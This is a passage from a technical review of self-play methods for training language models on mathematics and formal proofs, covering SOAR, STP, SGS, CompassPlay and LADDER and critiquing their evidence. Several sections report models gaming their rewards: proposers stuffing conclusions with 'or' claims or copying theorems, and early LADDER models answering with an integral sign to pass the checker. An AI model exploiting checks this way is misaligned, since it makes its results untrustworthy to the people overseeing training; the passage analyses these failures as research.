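Four times the rollouts is also far less computation than SOAR used. Each SOAR run took 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or about 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours, which is 16 to 20 times the roughly 96 GPU-hours needed to train one fresh solver. Running direct training for longer wouldn't have closed the gap in scores, because its test scores fell in the later stages, and one question set can train many solvers. But the experiment doesn't compare equal amounts of computation if the search for questions is counted.

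### Rewarding progress instead of difficulty

To test whether the reward mattered, Sundaram and colleagues trained three proposers the same way but with a learnability reward like Absolute Zero's. This reward was based on how often the solver matched the proposer's answer in 32 attempts. Its expected value is highest when the solver succeeds about 11% of the time, so these proposers had an incentive to write questions that the solver usually fails.

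Solvers that practised on questions from the three learnability proposers reached 14.1% on MATH, compared with 19.1% for solvers that practised on questions from SOAR's proposers. One learnability proposer accounts for much of the difference. Its questions led to little or no progress on any of the three benchmarks, while some of the other proposers' questions worked very well. If solvers trained with that proposer stayed at the starting model's 7.5%, the other two proposers would have averaged about 17.4%, not far below SOAR.

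The grounded reward may therefore be more reliable than the learnability reward without being much better when both work. Even the difference in reliability rests on few cases. None of the eight SOAR proposers (four on each benchmark) failed. If failures were unrelated to the reward, a single failure among the 11 proposers would still occur in one of the three learnability proposers 27% of the time.

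The difference in variety is clearer. Sundaram and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct questions a set effectively contains, given how similar the questions are in meaning. They standardised every score to 128 questions.

| Source of the questions | Vendi score |
|---|---|
| Untrained proposer | 34.91 |
| SOAR proposer trained on HARP | 34.66 |
| SOAR proposer trained on MATH | 31.99 |
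| Saved SOAR questions | 28.33 |
| Learnability proposer | 10.82 |

The learnability reward rose smoothly during training while the variety of questions fell, as we would expect if the proposer had found a narrow type of question that scored well. A grounded reward makes it harder to score well this way, because repetitive practice is less likely to help with varied targets.

On MATH and HARP, solvers that practised on questions from the untrained proposer beat solvers trained directly, and the best of these runs did about as well as runs with SOAR's questions. SOAR mainly made good results more consistent. On OlympiadBench, the learning curves for trained and untrained proposers largely overlapped. Sundaram and colleagues describe SOAR itself as sharpening, in which RL makes a proposer more likely to write useful questions that it could already write occasionally.

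In the standard version, the proposer writes a question and its answer in one response. The benefit disappeared when it wrote the question first and then the answer in response to a separate prompt. No run with this change got past one promotion, and solvers trained on the resulting questions scored between 8.0% and 11.4% on MATH, about the same as with direct training.

### Questions with wrong answers

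SOAR has no program to check the proposer's answers, and many of them are wrong. Sundaram and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge samples of 375 to 384 questions from each source.

| Source of the questions | Well-posed (%) | Correct answer (%) | Arithmetic error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained proposer | 53.6 | 23.2 | 23.7 |
| Learnability proposer | 63.5 | 55.5 | 5.7 |
| SOAR proposer | 70.0 | 36.5 | 29.0 |
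| Saved SOAR questions | 64.6 | 32.8 | 25.0 |

Only about a third of the saved questions had a correct answer, though nearly two thirds made mathematical sense. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that the structure and coherence of the questions matter more than correct answers for a solver that has stopped improving. R-Zero's solver also kept improving when about half its labels were wrong.

The example questions in the paper are simple. One asks for the area of a path 1 metre wide around a garden measuring 15 by 8 metres, and gives the correct answer, 50. Another asks for the chance of drawing a blue or green item from a bag of 8 red, 5 blue and 5 green ones. Later in training, the questions contain more equations, but some of the questions are meaningless. One gives the formula $f(x)=(x^2+1)/(x-1)$ and asks for the value of $x$, with 2 as the answer.

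It is less clear that wrong answers are harmless. If the solver never reproduces a wrong label, no rollout counts as correct and the solver learns little from the question. Most of the improvement could then come from the third of the questions that have correct answers. If the solver does reproduce a wrong label, training rewards a mistake. This may happen fairly often because the proposer and solver began as the same model.

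The comparison between proposers can't separate these possibilities. The learnability proposer gave more correct answers, but its questions were much less varied, so its worse results could come from the lack of variety alone. A better test would keep SOAR's questions, correct the answers and repeat the training.

### How unsolved the problems were

Some problems will have passed SOAR's filter by chance. If the model's true success rate on a problem is 0.3%, it fails all 128 attempts 68% of the time, and it then has a 9% chance of solving the problem in the next 32. Without further training, the starting model solved 7.5% of the hard MATH test problems within 32 fresh attempts.

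Sundaram and colleagues acknowledge this on their project page. They calculate that if all success rates were equally likely beforehand, a problem with 128 failures would still have a 72% chance of a pass@32 of at least 8%. But that assumption also implies an average pass@32 of about 20%, far above the measured 7.5%, so most of the problems were evidently harder than it suggests.

Which problems count as unsolved also depends on the sampling and grading. Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (*Beyond Repeated Sampling*, 2026) ran the same Llama model with different settings and found 424 MATH problems that it failed 100 times. SOAR's filter left 719 after 128 failures, even though more attempts should leave fewer problems. The model then solved 25.2% of the 424 when given 50 more attempts at each. Labiad and colleagues also found that a much larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, solved 19.0% of a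 set of problems within 128 more attempts after failing each of them 128 times.

Sundaram and colleagues took 32 samples per problem and report nothing for larger k, but their figures allow a rough extrapolation. The starting model's scores on MATH fit the curve $k/(k+395)$ almost exactly. Success rates that follow a Beta(1, 395) distribution would produce this curve, and nearly all of those rates would be below 1%.

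| Attempts (k) | Starting model, measured (%) | $k/(k+395)$ (%) | After training with SOAR questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| 16 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 13.0 |
| 32 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 18.9 |
| 92 | – | 18.9 | – |
| 128 | – | 24.5 | – |

If the curve continues to hold, the starting model would need about 92 attempts to match what the trained solver achieves with 32. By that estimate, training helped about as much as tripling the number of attempts. A similar curve for HARP gives about 66 attempts. The trained solver's advantage also shrank from about sixfold with one attempt to 2.5-fold with 32, so the curves might meet at a few hundred attempts, as they do in many of the comparisons by Yue and colleagues.

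SOAR raised the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, and it improved results on a problem set where direct RL had stalled. But it gives no evidence that the solver found answers the starting model would virtually never have produced. Much of its success may be on problems that the starting model already solved once in a few hundred attempts.

### New content or steadier training

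Direct training on these problems did produce some correct answers. At the start, pass@32, the chance that a group of 32 rollouts contains at least one correct answer, was about 7.5%. With eight problems per update, 46% of updates would include at least one such group. With 128 rollouts per problem, the curve above implies that 89% would. Direct training stalled despite having these correct answers to learn from, so the synthetic questions may have helped by making the training signal stronger and more regular, without teaching the solver any mathematics that the hard problems require.

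The promoted solver is the best evidence for this interpretation. It trained for only a few dozen updates on SOAR's questions and never on the hard problems, yet it reached 18.1% on MATH, almost as high as the solvers that also trained on the hard problems. So few updates on questions about garden paths and bags of coloured items seem unlikely to have taught it new techniques for competition mathematics. They could more easily have strengthened general habits, such as working carefully and completing a solution.

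Finishing could matter because each attempt was limited to 1,024 tokens. The solver was also rewarded for formatting, earning 120 points for a correct answer, 10 or 20 for a wrong one in the required format, and nothing for a response without a formatted answer. But direct training used the same limit and rewards, so learning the format can't alone explain why training on the synthetic questions worked better. Sundaram and colleagues don't report how often each solver finished, which would help show whether finishing mattered.

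Yang's study of released RL models also makes new content seem less likely. Yang compared successful solutions from RL-trained models with failed ones from their base models, and looked for steps that appeared only in the successful solutions. A human reader confirmed ten such steps in a random sample, but nine of them appeared in other samples from the base model.

Some of SOAR's results suggest that the choice of questions matters. On HARP, practice on the saved questions worked better than the same kind of practice on 128 real HARP questions. On MATH, solvers kept improving after they switched from the synthetic questions to the hard problems, so the practice seems to have made the hard problems easier to learn from. But after this second stage, the solvers scored only slightly higher than the promoted solver at pass@32, by less than 1 point, although their single-attempt accuracy was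 1.7%, compared with the promoted solver's 1.0%.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could group the target problems by the techniques they require and have the solver practise only some of those techniques. If the questions teach content, the solver should improve mostly on the targets that require the practised techniques. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in their programming puzzles, where only practice with similar reasoning helped. If any reasonable set of easier questions helps about equally, as the results with random real questions on MATH suggest, then SOAR's questions are useful warm-up exercises, and "stepping stones" is too strong a term.

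The trained proposer was no better than the starting model at solving the hard problems. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that a model can write useful practice questions for problems it can't solve. The results support this, but it is less surprising if the questions don't need to lead towards any particular solution, since a person who can't solve olympiad problems can still write school exercises.

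### Targets that practice does not move

Like direct RL, SOAR can fail to get a training signal. If none of the four question sets helps the solver answer any of the 64 sampled targets, all four rewards are equal and the proposer learns nothing. *GASP* (2026), which studies guided self-play for programming, notes that the reward can be sparse or noisy when the targets are extremely hard. SOAR worked on problems that the starting model solved about once in 400 attempts on average, but it might get no signal from problems that the model solves once in a million.

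*CompassPlay* (2026) reports that the reward was coarse in its reimplementation of SOAR with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on programming tasks. In each cycle, the 256 candidate questions received only two to four different reward values. This was a single run of 20 cycles with some changes to the recipe, so its lower final accuracy is weak evidence of how well the original method works.

CompassPlay replaces the repeated solver training with a calculation. It computes the gradient that would make a verified solution to the proposed task more likely, and another that would make solutions to a set of reference problems more likely. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

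$$r(x)=\frac{\langle g(x),g_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}.$$

A positive value means that a small step towards solving the task should also help with the reference problems. Each question gets its own reward, and no solver has to train first. In three runs of 200 steps, training with this reward scored an average of 1.5 points higher in programming and 2.7 in mathematics than training with Absolute Zero's. A run took 95 GPU-hours, compared with 109 for 20 cycles of the SOAR reimplementation. But the reference set consisted of 32 MATH problems with worked solutions, which don't exist for problems that nobody has solved. SOAR needs only the final answers to its targets.

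All of SOAR's published figures come from one 3-billion-parameter model. Sundaram mentions in *Self-improving at the Frontier of Learnability* that new results with an 8-billion-parameter model show the same trends, but gives no numbers.

Sundaram and colleagues also imagine a future model trained on the whole mathematical literature. They suggest that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproven conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, might already be latent in what the model has learned, and that the right sequence of intermediate lemmas could make the proof learnable. SOAR's experiments are far from this, since its questions are mostly short exercises and don't build on one another.

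The Riemann hypothesis has since been proved with AI. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof on November 20, 2026, found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The simpler setting resembles a stepping stone, but Alpöge chose it and used it to direct a search. Anthropic doesn't appear to have disclosed whether Claude's training included generated practice problems like SOAR's, so the proof isn't evidence for or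 against the method.

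## Self-play on formal proofs (SGS)

About two thirds of the answers in SOAR's saved questions were wrong, because no program checked what the proposer wrote. Formal mathematics avoids this problem. In Lean, a theorem and its proof are both code, and a program checks that every step of the proof follows. The proposer writes only a statement, without an answer that could be wrong, because the program can check any proof the solver finds. The solver also can't earn a reward by guessing the final answer.

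However, the checker accepts any valid proof, whether or not the statement is worth proving. A statement with contradictory premises can be proved from the contradiction alone. The solver also wastes every attempt at a false statement with consistent premises, because no proof exists.

A perfect checker doesn't prevent sharpening either. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) trained a Lean prover with GRPO on 9,600 theorems and tested it on 200 others. The trained model did much better than the original with up to 16 attempts per theorem, but worse with several hundred. When a group of attempts contained several correct proofs, GRPO usually raised the probability of the most likely ones and almost never raised that of the least likely.

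To correct this, they reduced the reward for a correct proof by up to a quarter, with larger reductions for proofs the model was more likely to write. Together with a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, this improved results at large numbers of attempts and slightly lowered them at one or two. They also counted how many training theorems each model solved in a single pass through the training set, with 32 attempts per theorem. The original model solved 7,707, ordinary GRPO 7,860 and the best variant 8,065. Ordinary GRPO gained on this count even though it lost coverage on the held-out theorems. Sharpening alone could produce a higher count of solved training problems, and ruling that out would require giving the original model a very large number of attempts.

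### STP and conjectures from solved problems

*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) added self-play to the same starting model. That model's training data already included proofs from expert iteration, in which a model repeatedly trains on its own verified proofs. The targets in *STP* came mainly from LeanWorkbook, a set of about 89,000 statements translated from ordinary mathematical language.

The proposer, called the conjecturer in the paper, receives a theorem that the model has already proved, the proof, and a lemma from that proof, and writes a related statement. For example, given the theorem that $1+x^2\le(1+x)^2$ when $x$ is between 0 and 1, it produced the more general $(1+x)^{2n}\ge 1+x^n$ for every whole number $n\ge1$. The solver makes 32 attempts at each new statement and at each target it hasn't yet proved.

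The proposer then trains on its statements that the solver proved at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts. The proof must also use the given lemma. To discourage needlessly complicated statements, Dong and Ma remove the 20% of these statements whose proofs are shortest relative to the length of the statement. They give more weight to statements that resemble the unproved targets, so the targets influence the proposer even though its prompts contain only solved theorems.

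After 241 million attempted proofs, STP had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, about twice the previous best of 13%. It improved faster than expert iteration and parallel sampling, which keeps sampling from an unchanged model. A separate run in another proof language, Isabelle, helps explain why. At one checkpoint, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at unproved targets succeeded, while the solver proved at least 47% of the generated statements, which gave it far more correct proofs to learn from.

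Dong and Ma also tested the final model on miniF2F, which includes high-school and competition problems, and ProofNet, which has college-level ones. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. The last column is for a model whose self-play excluded both benchmarks' validation problems.

| Test | Attempts per problem | Starting model | STP | STP on LeanWorkbook only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
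| miniF2F | 128 | 50.4 | 61.2 | 57.2 |
| miniF2F | 3,200 | 53.3 | 65.0 | 61.1 |
| ProofNet | 128 | 15.9 | 19.5 | 18.0 |
| ProofNet | 3,200 | 21.0 | 23.9 | 23.1 |

On miniF2F, STP's lead over its starting model was slightly larger with 3,200 attempts than with 128, whereas RL's advantage usually shrinks as attempts increase. DeepSeek's RL version of the starting model needed 102,400 attempts to reach 60.2%, and STP exceeded that score with 128. This is good evidence that coverage rose at a stated number of attempts on problems outside the training set.

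It is less clear how much of the gain came from the synthetic problems. STP's supervised training also used human-written proofs from Mathlib, Lean's main library. When Dong and Ma retrained the final model without the proofs of generated statements, its scores with 128 attempts were only 2 to 3 points lower. But the generated statements had helped the solver find many of the LeanWorkbook proofs that remained in the training data.

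### How SGS chooses practice problems

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-play stops improving over long runs because the proposer learns to write artificially complex problems, which earn a high difficulty reward but don't help the solver with its targets. Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), the paper's method, shows the proposer the unsolved targets and adds a third model, the guide, to judge the quality of the proposer's problems. All three models start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter prover.

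Each round has four steps:

1. For every target that the solver has never solved, the proposer writes a simpler statement that should help to prove it.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new statement, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The guide scores each new statement.
4. The solver trains on correct proofs, and the proposer trains on the rewards its statements earned.

If the solver proves a new statement in a share $s$ of its attempts, the proposer earns

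$$R=(1-s)\,R_{\text{guide}}.$$

The reward is zero if $s=0$ or if $s$ is among the highest 30% in the batch. Because it multiplies difficulty by quality, a statement has to do reasonably well on both. The guide rates relevance to the target from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundant premises as 0 (none) or 1. The quality score is

$$R_{\text{guide}}=\max\big(0,\ \text{relevance}+(2-\text{complexity})+(1-\text{redundancy})\big),$$

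except that a complexity of 3 or 4 sets it to zero. Suppose the solver proves a statement in two of eight attempts, and the guide gives it a relevance of 4, the simplest kind of conclusion and no redundant premises. It earns $0.75\times7=5.25$. A harder statement that the solver proves once in eight attempts earns nothing if its conclusion is too complex.

The formula penalizes complicated statements more than irrelevant ones. An unrelated statement with a relevance of 1 can still get half the maximum quality score if it is simple and has no redundant premises.

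The guide also relied on input from people and another model. Bailey and colleagues developed its instructions by reading problems from a long test run and telling it to give lower scores to problems with the flaws they had found. They then fine-tuned it on 2,048 examples written by GPT-4.1 mini, mainly to teach it the right format. It received no further training during self-play.

The solver uses a simple form of RL called REINFORCE, restricted to problems that it solves in at most half of its attempts. Leaving aside a penalty for very long outputs, it minimises

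$$-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

for each correct proof $y$ of such a problem $x$. This makes the proof more likely, and wrong proofs contribute nothing. Without the restriction, easy problems would dominate the training, because a problem that the solver always solves supplies eight correct proofs per round and a hard one may supply only one.

### The main run

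Bailey and colleagues took their targets from Goedel-Pset, a large collection of problems translated automatically into Lean. They removed problems that either of two other provers solved too often, then randomly sampled 5,000 of the rest. They also tried to remove false statements, first by having a prover attempt their negations and later by asking GPT-5 mini. This left 3,323 targets. SGS went through them more than 230 times and generated over 6 billion tokens. That is about 1.8 million per target, roughly three times what STP used per LeanWorkbook statement.

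The main score is the share of targets solved at least once at any point in the run. To estimate where it would level off, Bailey and colleagues fitted the curve

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $C$ is the number of generations so far, $R_0$ the initial solve rate and $A$ the final one. The other two constants set the midpoint and steepness of the rise. For SGS, the fitted final solve rate was 67.1%, which they describe as 7% above that of the best of three RL methods trained on the targets alone.

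SGS also solved more targets than parallel sampling from the starting model. This comparison is a pass@k test at a very large k, about 1,200 attempts per target (4 million generations over 3,323 targets). It gives the starting model a fair chance to find rare solutions, unlike most comparisons between finished models. But SGS's solutions came from many successive versions of the model, so the result doesn't show that the final model has higher coverage than the first.

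SGS's lead over RL is smaller in the data than in the fitted curves. The RL baseline solved 1,977 of 3,323 targets (59.5%) in 4 million generations. SGS solved almost 10% of the remaining 1,346 in 8 million generations. Even if it also solved every target that RL had solved, its total would be about 2,110, or 64%. The measured lead was therefore at most about 4 percentage points, and the fitted 67.1% depends on progress continuing beyond the end of the run.

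Bailey and colleagues chose the 1,346 targets because one RL run had failed to solve them, so RL's score of zero on this set is guaranteed. They present the targets as problems that RL never solves, but a second RL run, or the same run continued to 8 million generations, might have solved some of them. For example, a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 30% chance of failing 1,200 times in a row, and then a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 1,200. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same number of generations and also report the targets that only RL solved.

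Some of the unsolved targets may also be false. If many of the 1,346 have no proof, SGS solved considerably more than 10% of those that do. Dong and Ma examined 20 unproved LeanWorkbook statements by hand and found that 13 were unprovable. Bailey and colleagues filtered their targets more carefully, but they kept statements for which GPT-5 mini's judgment was uncertain.

After 6.3 million generations, the 7B model trained with SGS had solved more targets than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B did with four attempts at each. By then, the 7B model had made about 1,600 attempts at each target, over about 200 passes through the set. The result doesn't show that it became the better prover, because the larger model had far fewer attempts.

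The two models are also closely related. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 7B model on proofs from the 671B model's RL training, then trained it with the same kind of RL. SGS's base model had therefore already been trained with RL and had learned from a stronger model. Its earlier training may have included some of SGS's target problems, because Ren and colleagues also drew problems from the Goedel project. SGS may have added proofs that its base model would rarely find, but the original pretrained model might have been able to find some of them before RL narrowed its outputs.

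The score covers only training problems. This matters less than it would for questions with known answers, because SGS is never given a proof of a target and has to find one itself. The solver's success rate within eight attempts also rose steadily, so it didn't forget old proofs as fast as it found new ones. But the run doesn't show whether practice made the solver better at theorems outside the training set. STP's results on miniF2F suggest that its solver did improve on such theorems.

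SGS therefore gives fairly good evidence that synthetic problems can help on a problem set where direct RL has nearly stalled. It also gives some evidence of higher coverage, because it beat parallel sampling at more than a thousand attempts per target.

### Whether the proposer needs to see the targets

Bailey and colleagues repeated the run with parts of SGS removed or changed.

| Version | Proposer sees a target | Guide | Proposer trains | Result |
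|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | yes | yes | yes | fitted final solve rate of 67.1% |
| No guide | yes | no | yes | fitted final solve rate of 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | yes | no | no | better than RL, worse than no guide |
| No targets shown | no | no | yes | no better than RL |
| CISPO as the solver's RL method | yes | yes | yes | about the same as CISPO alone |

Showing the proposer its targets made the most difference. Without a target in its prompt, the proposer was asked to write an interesting theorem from any area of mathematics and was rewarded only for difficulty. It produced many problems of suitable difficulty, but training on them gave no improvement over direct RL. The version without a guide used the same reward and did clearly better, apparently because each of its problems was based on an unsolved target.

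Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, offer a way to understand this failure. They picture theorems as points in a network and link two theorems if every prover under consideration has nearly the same success rate on both. A simple proposer moves at random from theorems the solver can prove to neighbouring ones. Suppose that for every finite set of theorems $A$,

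$$\kappa\,|\partial A|\ge\deg(A),$$

where $|\partial A|$ is the number of links leading out of $A$, $\deg(A)$ counts the links at each theorem in $A$, and $\kappa$ is a constant. This means that a fixed share of the links always leads to new theorems. Under some further assumptions about how the solver learns, the number of theorems it can prove then grows exponentially.

Exponential growth doesn't guarantee progress towards any particular target. Chen and Li point out that the new theorems could all be increasingly complicated arithmetic, for example. They propose also counting the theorems within a few links of those the solver can already prove, which favours a more varied set. Their theory takes the links as given, but a proposer has to find out which problems are close enough to a target to help.

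SOAR didn't show its proposer the targets either, but it rewarded the proposer for the solver's progress on them. The results may differ because a proposer needs information about the targets from either its prompt or its reward. That can't be the whole explanation, because questions from SOAR's untrained proposer, which had neither source of information, also helped on MATH and HARP.

The starting models may explain more. SOAR used a general instruction-tuned model that was weak at competition mathematics, so almost any reasonable practice could have helped it. SGS started from a specialist already trained with large-scale RL on Lean, so it probably had little left to gain from general practice. This fits the view that SOAR's questions were partly warm-up exercises. It also suggests that the choice of problems matters more once a model has had general practice.

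Bailey and colleagues offer some evidence that SGS's problems work as stepping stones. Among the last 300 targets that SGS solved, the solver trained on more of a target's practice problems as it came closer to solving that target. They would expect this if the practice helped, but a solver that was improving for other reasons would also solve more practice problems and more targets. The proposer was also learning to write more suitable problems at the same time. A stronger test would withhold practice problems for a random half of the targets and compare how many the solver eventually proved in each half.

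### Valid problems that don't help

Removing the guide lowered the fitted final solve rate by 1.6 points. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the curve to random halves of the data from the full run, the estimate had a standard deviation of 1.1%. If the estimate for the run without the guide is equally uncertain, the difference has a standard deviation of about 1.6%, as large as the gap. These figures also exclude variation between repeated training runs. The version with the guide was ahead throughout training, but the benefit could be small.

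The guide had a much clearer effect on the problems themselves. After about 4 million generations, the proposer without a guide began to write long conclusions that joined many claims with "or". The share of such conclusions rose above 80%, compared with less than 10% among the targets, and the average conclusion became nearly ten times as long as the average target's. The solver needs to prove only one of the claims, but it first has to find one that it can prove. Adding claims may be an easy way to make a problem difficult without new mathematics. Without the guide, the solver had more problems to train on than in the full version but solved fewer targets.

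In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that filtering tasks matters more for stability than reward design. In their experiments, a solver predicted the output of programs written by a proposer. The filter admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the filter, every reward they tried, even one for agreement among the solver's own answers, raised accuracy from 14% to at least 67%. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward.

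They also tried a simple artificial language in which each valid program has exactly one output. There, solvers rewarded for true answers stayed near their starting accuracy without a filter, while solvers rewarded for agreement still collapsed. Lean's checker also gives the solver reliable rewards, which may be why SGS kept improving even without its guide. A reliable checker can keep the solver from learning false proofs, but it doesn't make the proposer write useful problems.

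A fixed proposer avoids the drift towards complicated statements, and AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's Lean prover, uses a fixed problem generator. But in Bailey and colleagues' experiment, the solver soon learned to solve most of the problems the fixed proposer could write. Fewer and fewer new problems were hard enough to train on, and the run became increasingly like direct RL. A proposer that keeps learning can supply harder problems for longer, but it also has more opportunity to exploit its reward.

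*CompassPlay* gives another example of such exploitation, on the same 3,323 targets and with the same 7B starting model. Its proposer was given a theorem that the solver had already proved. The gradient-based reward compared each new statement with that theorem, so the easiest way to score well was to copy the theorem. After 75 rounds, 96% of the eligible statements were near-copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty reduced that share to below 0.5%.

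SGS has some protection against copying because its proposer sees only unsolved targets. The solver would usually fail to prove a copy, so the proposer would earn nothing for it. In the *CompassPlay* experiments, the corrected reward led to 2,031 solved targets after 150 rounds, compared with 2,010 for a reward based on difficulty alone. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference of 21 could easily be noise.

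### When the solver's proofs become too similar

Self-play also depends on the solver continuing to try different proofs. CISPO, the group-based RL method in the last row of the ablation table, computes advantages as GRPO does. When SGS used CISPO to train the solver, the solver's entropy collapsed rapidly, meaning its outputs lost variety. A solver that writes nearly the same proof every time will usually either solve a problem in all eight attempts or fail in all eight. SGS gives the proposer no reward in either case, so the proposer stopped learning too. The fitted final solve rate was almost the same as for CISPO without synthetic problems.

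Part of the difference may come from how each method treats problems the solver has nearly mastered. If the solver proves a theorem in seven of eight attempts, CISPO keeps training on it and strongly discourages the one failed attempt. SGS's usual method leaves the theorem out, so it does less to narrow the solver's choices. When Bailey and colleagues trained on the targets alone, that method still reduced entropy, but more slowly than CISPO did. When they added synthetic problems, entropy stayed stable. They suggest that a varied solver gives the proposer a better signal, and that the resulting problems then help keep the solver varied.

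Outputs also became less varied in Absolute Zero. Chae and colleagues found that the model kept more variety when proposing problems than when solving them, so varied problems alone may not be enough to keep the solver's outputs varied. Bailey and colleagues don't rule out CISPO for self-play, but they think it would need an explicit reward for entropy or a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

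## Training on variants of a single target problem

SGS generated practice for more than 3,000 targets and trained one solver on all of it. A more concentrated approach starts from a single target problem that a model fails. The model or another program generates hundreds to millions of related problems, RL trains a copy of the model on them, and the copy then tries the target again. Training for the next target starts again from the original model. This takes far more compute per problem than asking a model for an answer, but it directly tests whether related problems can serve as stepping stones, because all the practice is meant to help with one target.

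### Practice on easier integrals

Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025), in *LADDER*, worked on integration, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Their checker picks five random points between −10 and 10 and places an interval of width 0.1 around each. If a model proposes $F$ as the integral of $f$, the checker computes

$$F(b)-F(a)\quad\text{and}\quad\int_a^b f(x)\,dx$$

on each interval $[a,b]$, the second by numerical approximation, and accepts the answer if the two always agree to within 1%. Early models exploited it by answering with an integral sign instead of solving the integral, so Simonds and Yoshiyama added filters against such tricks.

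The model writes easier variants of each integral, then easier variants of those, up to three levels deep. When Simonds and Yoshiyama asked only for easier versions, the variants were repetitive. They got more variety by suggesting three to five specific changes in each prompt, such as lowering an exponent, and by asking for ten variants at a time. Some prompts also told the model to think like Euler or Gauss.

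Asking for an easier problem didn't guarantee one. The paper gives this example of a path through the tree:

$$\int\frac{x^2+1}{x^4+2x^2+1}\,dx\;\to\;\int\frac{x^2}{x^4+1}\,dx\;\to\;\int\frac{1}{x^2+1}\,dx\;\to\;\int\frac{1}{x^2}\,dx$$

The first denominator is $(x^2+1)^2$, so the original integrand simplifies to $1/(x^2+1)$, which is also the third integral on the path. The second integral is the hardest, because its answer combines logarithms and arctangents. Simonds and Yoshiyama acknowledge that many variants were harder than their parents, and that a computer algebra system couldn't solve about 8% within five seconds. The model learned nothing from problems it never solved, so these mostly wasted computation.

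The main experiment used Llama-3.2-3B and 110 university-level integrals that GPT-4o could solve but the Llama model couldn't. Ten of the integrals were used to generate about 5,000 variants, and the other 100 were the test set. One copy of the model was then trained with GRPO on the variants, and another on the ten originals.

| Training | Accuracy on 100 test integrals |
|---|---|
| None, one attempt | 1% |
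| None, ten attempts | 2% |
| RL on the ten original integrals | at most 3%, then 0% within 30 steps |
| RL on about 5,000 variants | 82% |

(The paper sometimes gives the starting figure as 2%, which is the score with ten attempts.)

This is one of the largest gains from synthetic problems in this literature, but the variants were made from integrals that weren't in the test. The experiment therefore shows that practice on mostly easier integrals transferred to other, harder ones. It doesn't test whether training on variants of a particular problem helps a model solve it.

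The control also does not isolate the effect of difficulty. One copy trained on 5,000 problems and the other on ten, so the runs differed in the amount and variety of practice too. The second copy's fall to zero may have come partly from the reward for correct formatting, which is all GRPO can reinforce when every answer in a group is wrong. A better comparison would have trained the second copy on several thousand integrals as hard as the originals.

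Ten attempts per integral are weak evidence of what the starting model could eventually have solved. Suppose it solved two test integrals and failed ten times on each of the other 98. Those 980 failures are compatible with an average success rate of up to 0.3%. If every one of the 98 had that rate, the starting model would have solved about 82% of them within about 560 attempts at each. LADDER made a set of problems trainable and raised coverage at ten attempts, but it may have done so by sharpening solutions that the starting model already produced once in several hundred attempts.

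Overlap with the test could explain only a small part of the gain. Five of the 5,000 variants matched test problems exactly, and exact matching would miss equivalent integrals written differently, like the first and third in the example. But the model never saw a worked solution and had to solve any overlapping problem itself. The integrals it still failed after training usually required combining several techniques or using an unfamiliar substitution.

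### One exam question at a time

Simonds and Yoshiyama next tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the 20-question qualifying exam of the 2025 MIT Integration Bee, a contest for the university's students. The model had already learned long reasoning by distillation from DeepSeek-R1. Training on 9,000 variants of questions from the 2010–2024 exams raised its score from 50% to 73%, averaged over three runs. GPT-4o scored 42% and OpenAI's o1 scored 80%. They don't report training the model on the past questions themselves, so it isn't clear how much the variants added.

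For each question the model still got wrong, they then generated about 800 variants and ran 100 steps of RL on those variants. They counted the question as solved if the model produced a correct answer to it at any point. This solved three or four more questions, each after 3 to 30 steps, and raised the score to 90%. Giving 100 attempts at each question to the model that scored 73% worked less well.

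That comparison is more convincing than the one with ten attempts, although the training used much more computation than 100 attempts. At the earlier run's batch size of 128, even 30 steps involve at least 3,840 rollouts. The 90% also depends on a checker that recognises the first correct answer, so it isn't comparable with o1's score, as Simonds and Yoshiyama point out.

Without the earlier practice on past exams, the original 7B model solved none of the extra questions within 100 steps of training on variants of each target. Variants of one question apparently couldn't replace broader practice in integration, at least in that many steps.

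Two questions stayed unsolved throughout. One was

$$\int\sqrt[3]{x\sqrt[4]{x\sqrt[5]{x\sqrt[6]{x\cdots}}}}\;dx.$$

The exponent of $x$ is $\frac13+\frac1{3\cdot4}+\frac1{3\cdot4\cdot5}+\cdots$, which equals $2e-5$. Once a solver recognises this series, the integral is as easy as that of any other power of $x$. A variant with only two or three nested roots would be simpler, but it wouldn't involve the series for $e$ at all, so practice on it might never teach the step that matters. The other question was

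$$\int\frac{e^{2x}(x^2+x)}{(xe^x)^4+1}\,dx.$$

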